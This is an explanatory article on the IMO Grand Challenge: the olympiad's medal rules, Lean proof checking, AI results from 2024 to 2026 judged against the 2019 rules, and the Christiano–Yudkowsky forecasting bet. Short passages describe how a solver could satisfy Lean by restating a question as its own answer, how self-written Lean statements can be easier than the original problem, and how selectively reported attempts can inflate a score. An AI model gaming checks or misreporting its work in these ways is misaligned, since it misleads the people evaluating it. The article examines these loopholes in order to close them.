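# The IMO Grand Challenge: its rules, the bet on it, and what AI gold medals meant for forecasts

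## The olympiad, machine-checked proof and the rules proposed in 2019

The IMO Grand Challenge is a public challenge to build an AI system that can win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the yearly contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Microsoft researchers Daniel Selsam and Leonardo de Moura launched it with a few colleagues in September 2019. They asked for an open-source system whose proofs a computer program called Lean can check. Forecasters had already borrowed the challenge's rules for their own questions when AI systems reached gold-medal scores without Lean. Whether anyone has met the challenge therefore depends on how the olympiad awards medals, what a Lean proof establishes, and exactly what the 2019 proposal required.

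### How the olympiad awards medals

Each country may send up to six contestants. They get three problems and four and a half hours on each of two consecutive days, with no books, calculators or computers. The participating countries propose the problems, a committee in the host country shortlists them, and the Jury, made up of the team leaders and a chair, picks the six problems for the contest. The IMO's *Regulations* require proposals to be new to competitions, so nobody can have learned the solutions from an earlier contest.

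Contestants write proofs in their own language, and each problem earns a whole number of points from 0 to 7. The team's leaders and coordinators appointed by the host read the scripts independently, then meet to agree on a score. They use a marking scheme that sets how many points an incomplete solution earns. The people who draft the scheme have to anticipate what students will write because, as the blogger and former coordinator vEnhance points out, they have not yet seen any students' papers.

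The Jury decides the medals last. No more than half the contestants should get one, unless two thirds of the Jury agree to exceed that limit, and gold, silver and bronze should be roughly in the ratio 1:2:3. About a sixth of the medals are therefore gold, which is one for every twelve contestants. *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices* (Myers, 2026) describes a further precaution. Since 2015, the Jury has debated the boundaries using charts of how many medals each choice would produce, without seeing the underlying scores. In 2026 it settled on 55 golds, almost exactly a twelfth of the 666 contestants reported in MAA's *Team USA Takes Second Place at 67th IMO* (2026).

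The score needed for gold thus varies with the difficulty of that year's problems, and nobody knows it beforehand. The IMO's *Results* page gives 29 points out of 42 for 2024 and 35 for 2025. The British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026) gives 29 again for 2026. In 2021, a hard year, 24 was enough.

### What Lean checks

Lean is a proof assistant, a programming language in which people write mathematical statements and proofs so that a computer can check them. De Moura launched it in 2013. Its users maintain mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems. By 2020, mathlib held nearly everything a mathematics student learns in the first two years of university.

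An informal proof, one in ordinary mathematical prose, that two even numbers have an even sum takes one sentence: if a = 2m and b = 2n, then a + b = 2(m + n). A formal proof of the same fact in Lean looks like this:

```lean
theorem sum_of_evens (a b m n : ℕ) (ha : a = 2 * m) (hb : b = 2 * n) :
    ∃ k, a + b = 2 * k :=
  ⟨m + n, by rw [ha, hb, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

The first two lines state the theorem that if a = 2m and b = 2n, then a + b = 2k for some k. The third line proves it by using m + n as k, replacing a and b with their values, and multiplying out 2(m + n), which makes the two sides the same expression. Lean would have rejected the proof if it had used m times n instead.

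The command `rw` ("rewrite") is a tactic, a small program that builds a piece of the proof. Tactics may contain bugs, and so may an AI that combines them, but these bugs can't make Lean accept a false proof. Lean expands the proof into explicit logical steps, and a small separate part of the program, the kernel, checks each step against fixed rules. If the kernel accepts every step, the statement follows from Lean's axioms. The reader has to trust the kernel and the axioms, but not the person or AI that wrote the proof.

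A kernel can check a proof of the formal statement, but not whether that statement matches the English problem. Some of Lean's conventions make mistakes easy. For instance, division by zero gives 0, and so does 3 − 5 in the natural numbers. A careless translation can turn a hard problem into an easy one, or a false one. Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that drew up the 2024 shortlist, warns in *IMO Lean formalization conventions* that mistakes are especially likely in statements that nobody has tested by writing a formal solution. He would also accept only proofs that rest on Lean's three standard axioms. That excludes `native_decide`, a popular shortcut that relies on the result of running compiled code instead of a check by the kernel.

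### The announcement and the committee

On 7 September 2019, de Moura posted links to the new website on Zulip, the chat forum of Lean's users (*IMO Grand Challenge*, 2019). There was no prize money, but when someone asked about a reward, he promised glory and "AI legend status", among other things. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who won an IMO gold medal in 1987, wrote in the same thread that he had laughed when the idea came up at a conference that April. In September he still thought that aiming for gold was very ambitious, though he would not have been surprised if Lean solved the occasional problem.

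In *The IMO Grand Challenge*, slides from September 2020, Selsam (2020) listed the committee: de Moura, Buzzard, Reid Barton (University of Pittsburgh), Percy Liang (Stanford), Sarah Loos (Apple) and Freek Wiedijk (Nijmegen). When Massot (2019) asked in *Team* what the people on the website were there to do, Selsam answered that the list had no precise meaning yet, but that it named people who thought the challenge productive and would help develop the rules.

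In his slides, Selsam also explains the choice of contest. Olympiad problems need little background knowledge, can be stated precisely, and have solutions that a machine can check. Yet nearly everyone agreed that they were extremely hard, perhaps so hard that solving them would take general intelligence. People with no stake in AI write new problems every year, and somebody else already maintains the definition of success, a gold medal.

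Nobody on the team thought the goal was close. In Quanta Magazine's *At the Math Olympiad, Computers Prepare to Go for the Gold* (2020), de Moura said that if Lean entered that year's contest, "we'd probably get a zero". Lean could not yet express some of the concepts in the problems. The team planned to have people write formal proofs of old olympiad problems, extract from them the strategies that students learn (look at small cases, exploit symmetry, find an invariant), and train neural networks to choose among those strategies in a large search.

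### Why proofs in Lean

The proposed contest was "formal-to-formal" (F2F), meaning that the AI receives each problem as a Lean statement and must return a Lean proof. The website at first said the aim was to do without human judges. Commelin (2019), in *F2F*, asked whether people would then be unable to say why a machine deserved its medal, and Patrick Massot warned that olympiad judges might be offended. The surviving text of the IMO Grand Challenge page gives a milder reason, to "remove ambiguity about the scoring rules".

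In his reply to Commelin, Selsam described two competing aims. He wanted everyone to agree on the scoring in advance, because he feared that a panel of human markers would leave room for controversy. He also wanted to keep the spirit of the olympiad, which rewards ideas. If some elaborate mechanical procedure won gold with proofs that no one could follow, he would have seen that as a quirk of the test, not as progress in AI. The Lean kernel serves the first aim very well but hardly serves the second, because it accepts any valid proof, however ugly.

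Another reason for leaving natural language out was that Selsam did not expect it to work. In January 2023, in the Zulip thread *Current status?* (Lacker, 2020), Jason Rute, a regular there, recalled that Selsam had once thought it so hard for an AI to read and answer the problems in ordinary prose that he had promised, in a blog post, to resign if it happened. Selsam replied the next day that formal proof was now "the underdog", and that he had resigned, though only because he had a new job. He was extrapolating from the record of larger language models, which had predicted text better every time and gained better abilities as a result, and he saw plenty of room left to grow. He expected olympiad solutions in prose to come as a by-product of scaling, whereas formal proof needed a great deal of human labour that few people had a reason to supply. He conceded that the models of the day were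 nowhere near able to produce such solutions.

Selsam had become less strict about the formal requirement even earlier. Rute (2021), in *The Aim and Timeline IMO Grand Challenge*, suggested that the main question was just whether a computer could get gold and what that would take. Selsam agreed, and wrote that if a team won in natural language without formal proof, he would bet that the committee would agree the challenge had been won. His reply is good evidence of what he cared about as the founder, but weaker evidence about the rules, because it was one member's guess at a decision the committee had not made.

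### The other rules and what they were for

A proof counted only if the Lean kernel could check it in ten minutes, roughly the time a human judge spends on a script. Selsam relied mainly on this limit to prevent brute force. A machine could use a powerful general method that no contestant would be allowed to cite, but it would have to include a formal proof that the method works, and the kernel would have to check everything within the ten minutes. If proofs were still too low-level, the committee could shorten the time. Selsam first planned to let entrants use only results that contestants may quote without proof. Lean users objected that cutting mathlib down would be a lot of work for little gain, and he dropped the idea within two weeks.

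The AI would get no partial credit, because part marks require a marking scheme and someone to apply it, which the formal contest was meant to avoid. This rule can raise the score needed for gold. Each problem is worth seven points, so a machine can score only multiples of seven, and the number of problems it must solve is the gold cutoff divided by seven, rounded up. A cutoff of 28 takes four problems, and any cutoff from 29 to 35 takes five. Of the 27 contests from 2000 to 2026, seven had a cutoff of 28 or below. The other twenty, including those in 2024, 2025 and 2026, had cutoffs between 29 and 35 and so required five complete solutions.

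When the gold cutoff is 29, the rule can require a machine to solve one more problem than a student. One British contestant in 2026 solved four problems perfectly, scored a single point on another, and won gold with exactly 29. A machine with the same four solutions would have had 28 points, a silver-medal score. The rule made no such difference in 2025, when the cutoff was 35 and five perfect solutions were enough for a student or a machine.

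The proposed rules gave the AI the same four and a half hours as the students for each set of three problems, with no limit on computing power. Everyone can verify this time limit, and nobody has to decide how much computing power would be fair against a human contestant. However, a gold medal under these rules would not indicate how much the computing cost.

The system had to be open-source, public before the first day of the contest, and easy for others to reproduce. It could not query the internet. Early release stops a team from adjusting its program once the problems are out, and the internet ban stops the program from looking up solutions or getting help. Openness was also meant to let other scientists build on the winning method. Selsam doubted the openness rule most. In his 2020 slides, he summarised the rules as requiring only that a system be "checksummed" before the problems appeared,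 meaning that the team would record a digital fingerprint to prove that nothing had changed. In 2021 he wrote that full openness was ideal but might not be feasible, for example if the winner were a company's single billion-dollar model, and that the rules would then have to change.

The rules never changed, because nobody made them final. The website described them as "only a preliminary proposal". In May 2020, Rute (2020) was still asking in *Is this happening in 2020?* which version of Lean entrants should use and what form the problems would take. By January 2023 Buzzard, a member of the committee, reported that as far as he knew it was not active. The written conditions are strict, the founder expected to relax at least two of them, and there is no working body to decide which version counts.

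Myers, who was not on the committee, said in the same 2023 discussion what finished rules should ensure. The problems should be new and the system complete before they appear; the marking should be objective and open to outside checking; entrants should declare themselves in advance; and independent people should agree on the Lean translations before the contest. The 2019 proposal dealt with the first two. It did not ask teams to declare their entry, so a team could try privately and publish only if it did well, and it left the translations to later work.

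### Problems that ask for an answer

In some olympiad problems, the contestant has to prove a given statement. In others, the contestant has to find something, such as the least number with a certain property, and prove the answer is right. The second kind fits badly into a formal contest, which Selsam's slides listed as a caveat.

Skrivan (2022), in *meaning of "determine number"*, raised the difficulty of expressing "determine" in Lean, using the third problem of IMO 2006 as an example. That problem asks for the least real number M that makes a certain inequality hold, and the answer is 9√2/32. Eric Wieser proposed leaving a blank for the number, as in "2 + 2 = _". Johan Commelin, calling himself a troll, replied that "2 + 2" would fill that blank. In the same way, a machine asked for the smallest M with this property could answer "the smallest M with this property". It would still have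 to prove that a smallest M exists, but it would have skipped most of the problem, and Lean's kernel would accept the answer because it is true.

People in the thread proposed stricter formats to prevent a solver from restating the question as its answer, but they kept finding ways around them. Someone suggested asking for a polynomial that has the answer as a root, and Wieser wrote one that contained the restated question. Requiring plain numerals works when the answer is 9, but many answers are formulas, and then somebody has to say why a binomial coefficient is a proper answer and the sum it equals is not. The olympiad has no written test either, and human markers rely on recognising an answer when they see one. Myers looked up the 2006 marking scheme and found nothing on which expressions count as a legitimate form of 9√2/32.

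Myers's own solution accepts this. In his conventions, a "determine" problem has two blanks, one for the answer and one for the proof. Lean checks the proof, and a person checks that the answer is a real answer. His example is the problem of finding the exponents n for which aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. A proper answer is the set {1, 2}, and proving it means proving Fermat's Last Theorem. A cheat could instead copy the description of the set into the answer blank and finish with `rfl`, Lean's term for "a thing equals itself", and Lean would accept that too.

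The alternative is to write the correct answer into the statement and ask only for the proof, which Myers calls "easy mode". No human judge is needed then, but the machine is given an answer that the students had to find. How much this helps varies from problem to problem, and the 2019 text did not say which form it intended. The choice would have affected most of the 2025 paper, since Myers (2025), in *IMO 2025 problem statements*, noted that all five problems outside geometry were of the "determine" kind. Myers (2025), in *Suggested formalization conventions*, also argued that every entrant should work from one shared Lean version, prepared by outsiders under conventions published beforehand. If each company translates the problems itself, its score partly reflects the translation.

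### The AIMO Prize

In November 2023 a second contest appeared, the Artificial Intelligence Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Prize. Unlike the Grand Challenge, it had prize money, a $10 million fund from the trading firm XTX Markets. *AI Math Olympiad Prize* (Renshaw, 2023) reports that entrants must share their models publicly, much as the Grand Challenge had asked. But the problems and solutions are in ordinary language, so that people can read them, and entrants don't have to use Lean. Renshaw still thought formal proof was the best approach.

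Buzzard and de Moura, who were involved in the Grand Challenge, later joined the AIMO Prize's advisory committee, according to XTX Markets' *Updates*. The two contests could still have different winners, because an open model that writes excellent prose proofs could win the AIMO Prize but fail the Grand Challenge as written. A company that keeps its model private would fail both, however many problems the model solves.

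## What AI systems scored from 2024 to 2026, and which rules they met

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together formed the first AI system to come close to a gold medal, scoring 28 points in 2024, one short of gold. The system worked mostly in Lean, much as Selsam and de Moura had imagined. The companies that reached gold in 2025 used models that wrote ordinary prose. In 2026, AI systems solved all six problems both in prose and in Lean.

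### How AlphaProof works

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that treats proving a theorem as a game. A position is the set of available facts and remaining goals that Lean displays partway through a proof. A move is a tactic, and the program wins when no goals remain. The design comes from AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go.

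AlphaProof needed far more theorems to practise on than people have written in Lean. The team therefore trained a version of Gemini, Google's language model, to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean, a process called autoformalisation. They began with around a million problems, and Nature Asia (2025) reports that these produced 80 million Lean statements, an average of about 80 per problem. Many were mistranslations. A mistranslation in a contest would make AlphaProof answer the wrong question, but it does little harm in training, because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that AlphaProof can practise proving or disproving.

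A neural network with three billion parameters suggests tactics for each position and estimates how much of the proof remains. Each tactic subtracts one point, so a position that needs twelve more tactics is worth −12. When a tactic splits the goal into several cases, all of them need a proof, but AlphaProof values the position only by the case with the longest proof. If the cases need three, five and twelve tactics, the position is still worth −12.

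The program uses these suggestions and estimates to search a tree of possible proofs, spending most of its effort on the branches that look promising. Lean checks every step. Whenever the search finds a complete proof or disproof, the network trains on it and becomes more likely to suggest the tactics that worked. The improved network can then solve problems that the previous one couldn't. This is reinforcement learning with a reward that comes entirely from Lean, so nobody has to mark millions of practice proofs.

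For the hardest problems, a language model also writes a very large number of variants, such as special cases, generalisations and possible lemmas. If a problem is about all positive integers, for example, a useful variant might cover only the even ones. AlphaProof trains on the variants in the same way until it can prove the original problem.

### One point short in 2024

People translated the 2024 contest problems into formal language by hand. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), AlphaProof then solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem. These included the contest's hardest problem, which only five contestants solved. AlphaProof had to find the answers as well as prove them.

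AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem 19 seconds after receiving the translation. Its symbolic engine works out the consequences of the facts in a diagram, and its language model proposes extra points to draw. Here the program added a point E that made angle AEB a right angle, which produced the similar triangles the proof needed. AlphaGeometry 2 does not use Lean. Neither program could solve the two combinatorics problems.

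Joseph Myers and the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers gave each of the four solutions full marks. Under the 2019 rules, only a complete fifth solution could have made up the missing point.

The systems were much further from meeting the time limit. Google DeepMind reports that they solved one problem within minutes but needed up to three days for the others. AlphaProof was still training on variants of the problems during the contest. This probably did not break the rule that a system must be complete beforehand, because the rule was aimed at adjustments by people and AlphaProof changed its own network without human help.

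### Gold in prose in 2025

DeepMind had also tried a natural-language version of Gemini on the 2024 problems, but said only that the results "showed great promise". In July 2025 a descendant of that system, an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, solved the first five of the six problems, as did an experimental model from OpenAI. Both scored 35 points, exactly the gold cutoff. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, within the students' two sessions of four and a half hours.

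The olympiad's own coordinators marked Google DeepMind's solutions, using the same criteria as for the students. OpenAI recruited three former IMO medallists, who marked each proof independently and then agreed on the score, so only Google DeepMind's gold was based on the olympiad's own marking. OpenAI announced its result on 19 July, the day of the closing ceremony. Critics said that the organisers had asked companies to wait another week so that attention would stay on the students. Noam Brown of OpenAI replied that the company had waited for the ceremony to end and that nobody had asked it to wait longer. Google DeepMind announced its result two days after OpenAI.

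Neither company used Lean. In the Zulip thread *gdm claims gold medal* (Thaman, 2025), a participant quoted Brown as saying that the IMO had offered months earlier to provide Lean versions of the problems right after the contest, and that OpenAI had declined because it wasn't planning to use Lean.

Two other companies did use Lean. ByteDance's Seed-Prover builds up a stock of lemmas that Lean has already checked and uses them in longer proofs. In three days it solved four problems and part of a fifth, for an official score of 30 points and a silver medal. It completed the fifth after the deadline. Aristotle, from the startup Harmonic, plans a proof in ordinary language, breaks the plan into lemmas and searches for a Lean proof of each. It solved five problems. Both companies relied on a separate engine for geometry, as DeepMind had in 2024, so only four of the five solutions came from Lean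 proof search. Gold required five complete solutions in 2025, so if a strict judge applying the 2019 rules had refused the geometry proof, Aristotle would have had 28 points and no gold.

The models available to the public that month did far worse. MathArena, a project that tests language models on new competitions, had each model write 32 solutions to every problem, automatically picked the most promising one and gave it to human judges. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 13 out of 42 points, below the 19 needed for a bronze medal.

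### What the markers could and could not check

Terence Tao, a Fields medallist and former IMO gold medallist, argued that a score means little unless you know the conditions under which it was earned. He asked people to imagine a team leader who gives the students several days for each problem, rewrites the questions in a more convenient form, lets the six students work together and gives them hints when they get stuck. The leader then submits only the best attempt, and quietly withdraws the team if none is good. Students who would have missed bronze under the normal rules might win gold this way. Tao said he would not comment on companies' self-reported results unless the company had disclosed its method before the contest.

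Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13 points in MathArena's test, too few for a medal. Yichen Huang and Lin Yang soon got correct solutions to five of the six problems, enough for gold, by having the same model repeatedly check and revise its drafts, without any new training.

Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, said that the IMO could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computing they had used and whether people had helped. But he said a correct proof is valid whoever produces it. He also confirmed that Google DeepMind had scored 35 points, and said the markers had found most of its solutions easy to follow.

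Dolinar's second remark is also the best reply to the sceptics. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both published their proofs, so any mathematician could mark them. Marking shows whether the proofs are correct, but not how many attempts a company discarded or what instructions it gave the model. DeepMind said that it had given Gemini some general hints on how to approach olympiad problems. Proofs in Lean would not have addressed Tao's concerns either, because the kernel checks only the finished proof, not how it was produced.

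### Full marks in 2026

The first perfect scores came from China. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reported 42 points for dots-note-3.0, a model from the social media company RedNote. Huawei announced the same score for its system, Celia. According to *IA alcança humanos e gabarita Olimpíada Internacional de Matemática* (Estado de Minas, 2026), companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam and had to return their answers by a deadline. Seven of the 666 human contestants had perfect scores.

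Anthropic tested its own model, Claude Opus 5, and described the procedure in the system card, the technical report released with the model. The model wrote four solutions to each problem, without tools or any program around it to organise repeated attempts. Three language models judged all 24 solutions correct, but two of them were Anthropic's own, which weakens this evidence. Anthropic also had human experts mark the first solution to each problem, a choice made in advance, and they gave all six full marks. Fixing the choice beforehand and reporting every attempt deals with Tao's worry about handing in only the best one. Anthropic limited the length of the output but apparently not the time. One solution exceeded the length limit, and Anthropic sampled it again with the model set to think less.

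In the same year AxiomProver, from the startup Axiom Math, proved all six problems in Lean. The program usually starts from ordinary language. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes researchers giving it a problem in prose, which it translates into Lean before looking for a proof.

### Why Lean was still harder for general models

AxiomProver was built for this work. *LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, June 2026) showed that general language models did much worse in Lean than in prose. Its benchmark, Lean-IMO-Bench, contains 60 olympiad-style problems that Lean experts translated by hand, half of them "Basic" and half "Advanced". The table gives the share of problems each system proved in Lean.

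| System | Basic | Advanced |
|---|---:|---:|
| Goedel-Prover-V2, an open model trained for Lean | 10.0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro on its own | 20.0% | 3.3% |
| Aristotle | 76.7% | 20.0% |
| Numina-Lean-Agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.7% | 43.3% |
| LEAP, running on Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.3% | 56.7% |

The first two models had 128 attempts at each problem, and the other three systems had two long runs. On average, a single attempt by Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 4.6% of the Basic problems and 0.2% of the Advanced ones. Its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had scored 55.2% and 17.6% with one attempt at a prose proof.

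Kung and colleagues conclude that mathematical reasoning was not what held the model back. The comparison with prose hardly supports this for the Advanced problems, since the prose score of 17.6% is also poor. A second test, in which they gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a correct prose proof and asked it only to translate it into Lean, is more convincing. The model still succeeded on 20.0% and 3.3% of the problems, no more than before, because it could not write a long Lean proof in one go without a mistake.

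LEAP gets around this by letting the model work in pieces. If a direct proof fails, the model proposes lemmas, and Lean checks that they would be enough to prove the theorem. A second call to the model judges whether the lemmas are easier than the original problem. LEAP then tries to prove them one at a time and stores each proved lemma for reuse. With LEAP, the same Gemini model's score on the Basic set rose from 20.0% to 83.3%. LEAP proved every problem in algebra and number theory but only two of the fourteen in geometry.

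By the summer, AI models could prove even an IMO geometry problem in ordinary Lean, with no separate engine. *MechGeo* (2026) gives such a proof for the geometry problem from that year's IMO. Claude Opus 4.8 helped to produce the Lean statement, and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the 569-line proof in about 82 minutes. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, as Myers had asked. The Lean statement allows some points to lie on the edge of a triangle, where the original problem puts them strictly inside. It therefore covers more cases than the original, so proving it also proves the original.

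### An open system that came too late

The models in these successes were mostly private. *MAGENTA* (Leang, Li and colleagues, September 2026) reported solving all six of that year's problems in Lean with models whose weights anyone can download. The model that does the mathematics, K2-Horizon-7B, has about seven billion parameters. It writes a solution in prose, a second model turns the problem and the proposed answer into a Lean statement, and a third tries to prove it. When the proof fails, a judge model decides whether the error is in the mathematics or the Lean code and sends the work back to that stage. The IMO problems took an average of 5.7 rounds of mathematical correction. When the team replaced this feedback with 8 to 16 fresh attempts per problem, the system proved one of the six.

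Because MAGENTA writes its own Lean statements, it could prove something easier than the problem it was set. Another judge model compares each statement with the original to prevent this. Leang and colleagues tested the judge's effect by running the system without it on the 30 problems of the 2026 AIME, an American contest with numerical answers. Lean accepted 11 proofs, five of them with wrong answers. With the judge, it accepted 19, all with the right answer. The 2019 proposal avoided this risk by having the contest supply the Lean statement.

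MAGENTA also appeared about two months after the contest, when solutions were already public. The many rounds of correction make it unlikely that the small model had simply memorised the solutions, but it may still have seen some of the ideas. The 2019 rules avoided this doubt by requiring a system to be released before the first day of the contest.

### The results against the 2019 rules

| System | Lean in and out | Students' time limit | Open-source beforehand | Gold score |
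|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (2024) | Except geometry | No, up to three days | No | No, 28 with gold at 29 |
| OpenAI's model (2025) | No | Yes | No | Yes, 35 with gold at 35 |
| Gemini Deep Think (2025) | No | Yes | No | Yes, 35 |
| Seed-Prover (2025) | Except geometry | No, three days | No | No, 30 by the deadline |
| Aristotle (2025) | Except geometry | Unclear | No | Only if the geometry proof counts |
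| RedNote's and Huawei's models (2026) | No | Unclear | No, though RedNote promised a release | Yes, 42 |
| Claude Opus 5 (2026) | No | No time limit reported | No | Yes, 42 |
| AxiomProver (2026) | Lean out, but usually prose in | Unclear | No | Yes, all six solved |
| MAGENTA (2026) | Lean out, prose in | Unclear | No, published afterwards | Yes, all six solved |

Within hours of Google DeepMind's announcement in July 2025, Lean's users had concluded that the result did not meet the challenge's conditions. Thaman congratulated the company but thought that a proprietary model could not qualify, and Junyan Xu added that the model had not used Lean. Eric Wieser, who had worked on AlphaProof, doubted that anyone was claiming to have met the conditions. One participant suggested that the committee might relax them, since the olympiad had confirmed the score and the challenge was surely meant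 to produce a result that others could verify and reproduce. Thaman objected that nobody could waive the criteria after the event.

Kevin Buzzard, who had been on the committee, then rejected that account of the challenge's purpose, writing that the intent "was absolutely to demand the use of interactive theorem provers and open source methods". His statement contradicted Selsam's 2021 guess that the committee would accept a win in natural language. The committee never ruled on the matter, but Buzzard's reading fits the written proposal better, since it explicitly called for both theorem provers and open source methods.

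There is no evidence that any open system released before the 2026 contest met every rule, and results on Lean-IMO-Bench make it unlikely that any could have. Goedel-Prover-V2, which anyone could download, proved none of the benchmark's 30 Advanced problems. Hilbert, an open-source program, proved two, but it combines Goedel-Prover-V2 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is a private model.

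## The bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky

The best-known forecast that uses the Grand Challenge's rules is a bet between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers who work on the dangers of advanced AI. They bet their credibility as forecasters, not money. Christiano put the probability of an AI winning a gold medal by 2025 at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16%. Both thought it unlikely, so the bet was about how surprised people should be if it happened.

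### From takeoff to the olympiad

In 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky were arguing about "takeoff", the transition from today's AI to systems far more capable than people. Christiano expected it to be gradual, with weaker systems changing the economy for years beforehand, while Yudkowsky thought it could be abrupt. In a discussion published by Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Rob Bensinger questioned one premise of the gradual view, that a single innovation almost never has a large effect. He suggested that some undiscovered algorithm might reason about science as well as a person while using little computing power, and that past innovations may be poor evidence of whether it exists.

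Such a disagreement is hard to turn into a bet. In the comments on Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Yudkowsky recalled naming several events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as someone spending $10 trillion to train a single AI model. Christiano did not expect that either, at least until people had faced the risk of AI with the wrong goals. He offered to bet on very fast economic growth, but Yudkowsky could hardly have won that bet before 2045 unless the world was about to end. A bet on an olympiad medal would at least be settled by 2025.

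Yudkowsky had said he would not be surprised if an AI met the IMO challenge in 2024. In November 2021 a reader suggested a bet, pointing out that Metaculus, a forecasting site, put the chance of success by 2025 at about 8%. Yudkowsky doubled the figure to "at least 16%". He then noticed the challenge's open-source rule, which he called a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could prevent a "yes" even if the technical capability existed. So he restated his 16% as the chance that the capability would exist by the end of 2025, shown, for example, on past olympiad problems the AI had not trained on. Christiano replied that he didn't care about open source either.

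Christiano first put the chance of an AI winning gold at 4%. He was relying on his memory of being at the IMO in 2008, so he went through the ten papers from 2011 to 2020 and imagined how a very good theorem prover would do on each. Gold looked out of reach on four papers and tough but possible on another four. On the other two, from 2011 and 2015, he could picture a machine winning gold. He had underestimated how often solving four problems is enough for gold, so he raised his estimate to 8%.

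He kept the 4% for a different event, an AI solving the hardest problem. He felt confident that machines would struggle with the hardest olympiad problems, especially those that fit no standard method. Students who can solve those problems tend to win gold, but a machine might win gold without solving them if that year's other problems happened to suit it. A commenter who had served on the jury of a similar contest gave the example of IMO 2015, where a program built for the purpose might have scored 35 points by grinding through two geometry problems, an equation in whole numbers and a functional equation, and solving one easy combinatorics problem.

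In February 2022, after OpenAI announced a theorem prover that had solved two IMO problems, Christiano published the terms of the bet. The AI had to exist before the contest and win gold at one of the IMOs from 2022 to 2025, within the Grand Challenge's time limits. In the separate forecast, the "hardest problem" usually meant problem 6. It meant problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra.

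That last exception applied in 2024, because problem 6 was an algebra problem and problem 3 was combinatorics. Under Christiano's rule, problem 3 was therefore the one that counted. AlphaProof solved problem 6 but not problem 3.

### What a win was worth

Christiano measured the stakes in bits of epistemic credit. One bit doubles the weight that an observer gives one forecaster relative to the other. The observer multiplies each man's weight by the probability he gave to what actually happened, so the credit is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

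- If an AI wins gold, Yudkowsky earns log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit.
- If no AI wins gold, Christiano earns log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits, about an eighth of a bit.

An observer who had trusted Christiano and Yudkowsky equally would give Yudkowsky two thirds of the total weight if an AI won gold, but would give Christiano only about 52% if none did. A gold would shift the weight more because both men expected no gold, and Christiano was only slightly more confident of that outcome.

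It takes many bets like this to show which forecaster is better. If the true chance of gold was 16%, Yudkowsky could expect to gain 0.05 bits. If it was 8%, Christiano could expect to gain 0.04. The better forecaster would need 20 to 25 such bets to gain one bit on average, which is why Christiano wished they had a bigger portfolio of bets. He also encouraged Yudkowsky to give a figure above 16% if he believed the chance was higher. At 32%, Yudkowsky would have gained two bits from a gold but lost 0.44 without one. After they exchanged emails, Christiano treated the forecast as exactly 16%.

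A commenter objected that doubling the weight given to Yudkowsky's views would be far too much, since neither man had put much effort into the question, and suggested multiplying it by about 1.05 instead. Christiano agreed. He replied that the arithmetic was right for two experts whom an observer judges only by their bets, but that this bet compared a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, while people wanted to know whose picture of AI was right. He moved the advice about doubling into a footnote and added that it would be reasonable not to update much at all.

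Christiano's changing estimate supports the objection. He doubled it from 4% to 8% within a week after looking at old olympiad papers, without any news about AI. If he had stayed at 4%, Yudkowsky would have earned two bits from the same gold medal. In 2025 Christiano called his early estimates a classic case of overrating the difficulty of tasks in one's own field, and suspected that a wish to be consistent had kept his final figure too low. So Yudkowsky earned part of his bit by judging olympiad papers better, which has little to do with takeoff.

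### The updates Christiano announced in advance

Christiano also wrote that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040, meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, from 25% to perhaps 40%. His probability of a hard (abrupt) takeoff would rise from 30% to 50%.

The rise from 25% to 40% takes the odds of transformative AI by 2040 from 1:3 to 2:3, a likelihood ratio of 2. He therefore thought an AI gold medal was twice as likely in a world that gets transformative AI by 2040 as in one that does not. For hard takeoff, the rise from 30% to 50% takes the odds from 3:7 to 1:1, a ratio of about 2.3. To be consistent, he also had to lower both probabilities slightly if no AI won gold. With an 8% chance of gold, the first should have fallen from 25% to about 23.7%, and the second from 30% to about 28.3%.

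Christiano added that if an AI won gold in only some of the years, and without being able to solve the hardest problems, his update would be "somewhat more limited but in the same direction". That is what happened. A silver or bronze would change nothing and earn Yudkowsky no credit, because Christiano already gave those results about a 20% chance. DeepMind's silver in 2024 therefore did not affect the score.

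Yet Christiano also argued that the bet was weak evidence about whether AI progress is continuous. The gradual view implies smooth progress in crowded fields, but few people had invested in theorem proving, and there was almost no past trend to extrapolate. Because the field had little economic value, a sudden advance there would not refute his expectation of heavy investment in the areas that matter most. He and Yudkowsky were also optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems, so the result could not show whose idea of intelligence was better. Christiano called the bet mostly a test of one intuition about a field he had never worked in.

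These reasons are hard to reconcile with the size of Christiano's update on hard takeoff, from 30% to 50%. He said a gold would suggest that engineering effort and social facts limit AI more than the slow growth of machine learning does. If theorem proving was behind mainly because nobody had tried hard, a determined team could improve it suddenly, and the same might be true of other neglected abilities. By 2025, though, several well-funded companies were competing for the medal, so the field was no longer neglected.

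### Settling the terms before the 2025 contest

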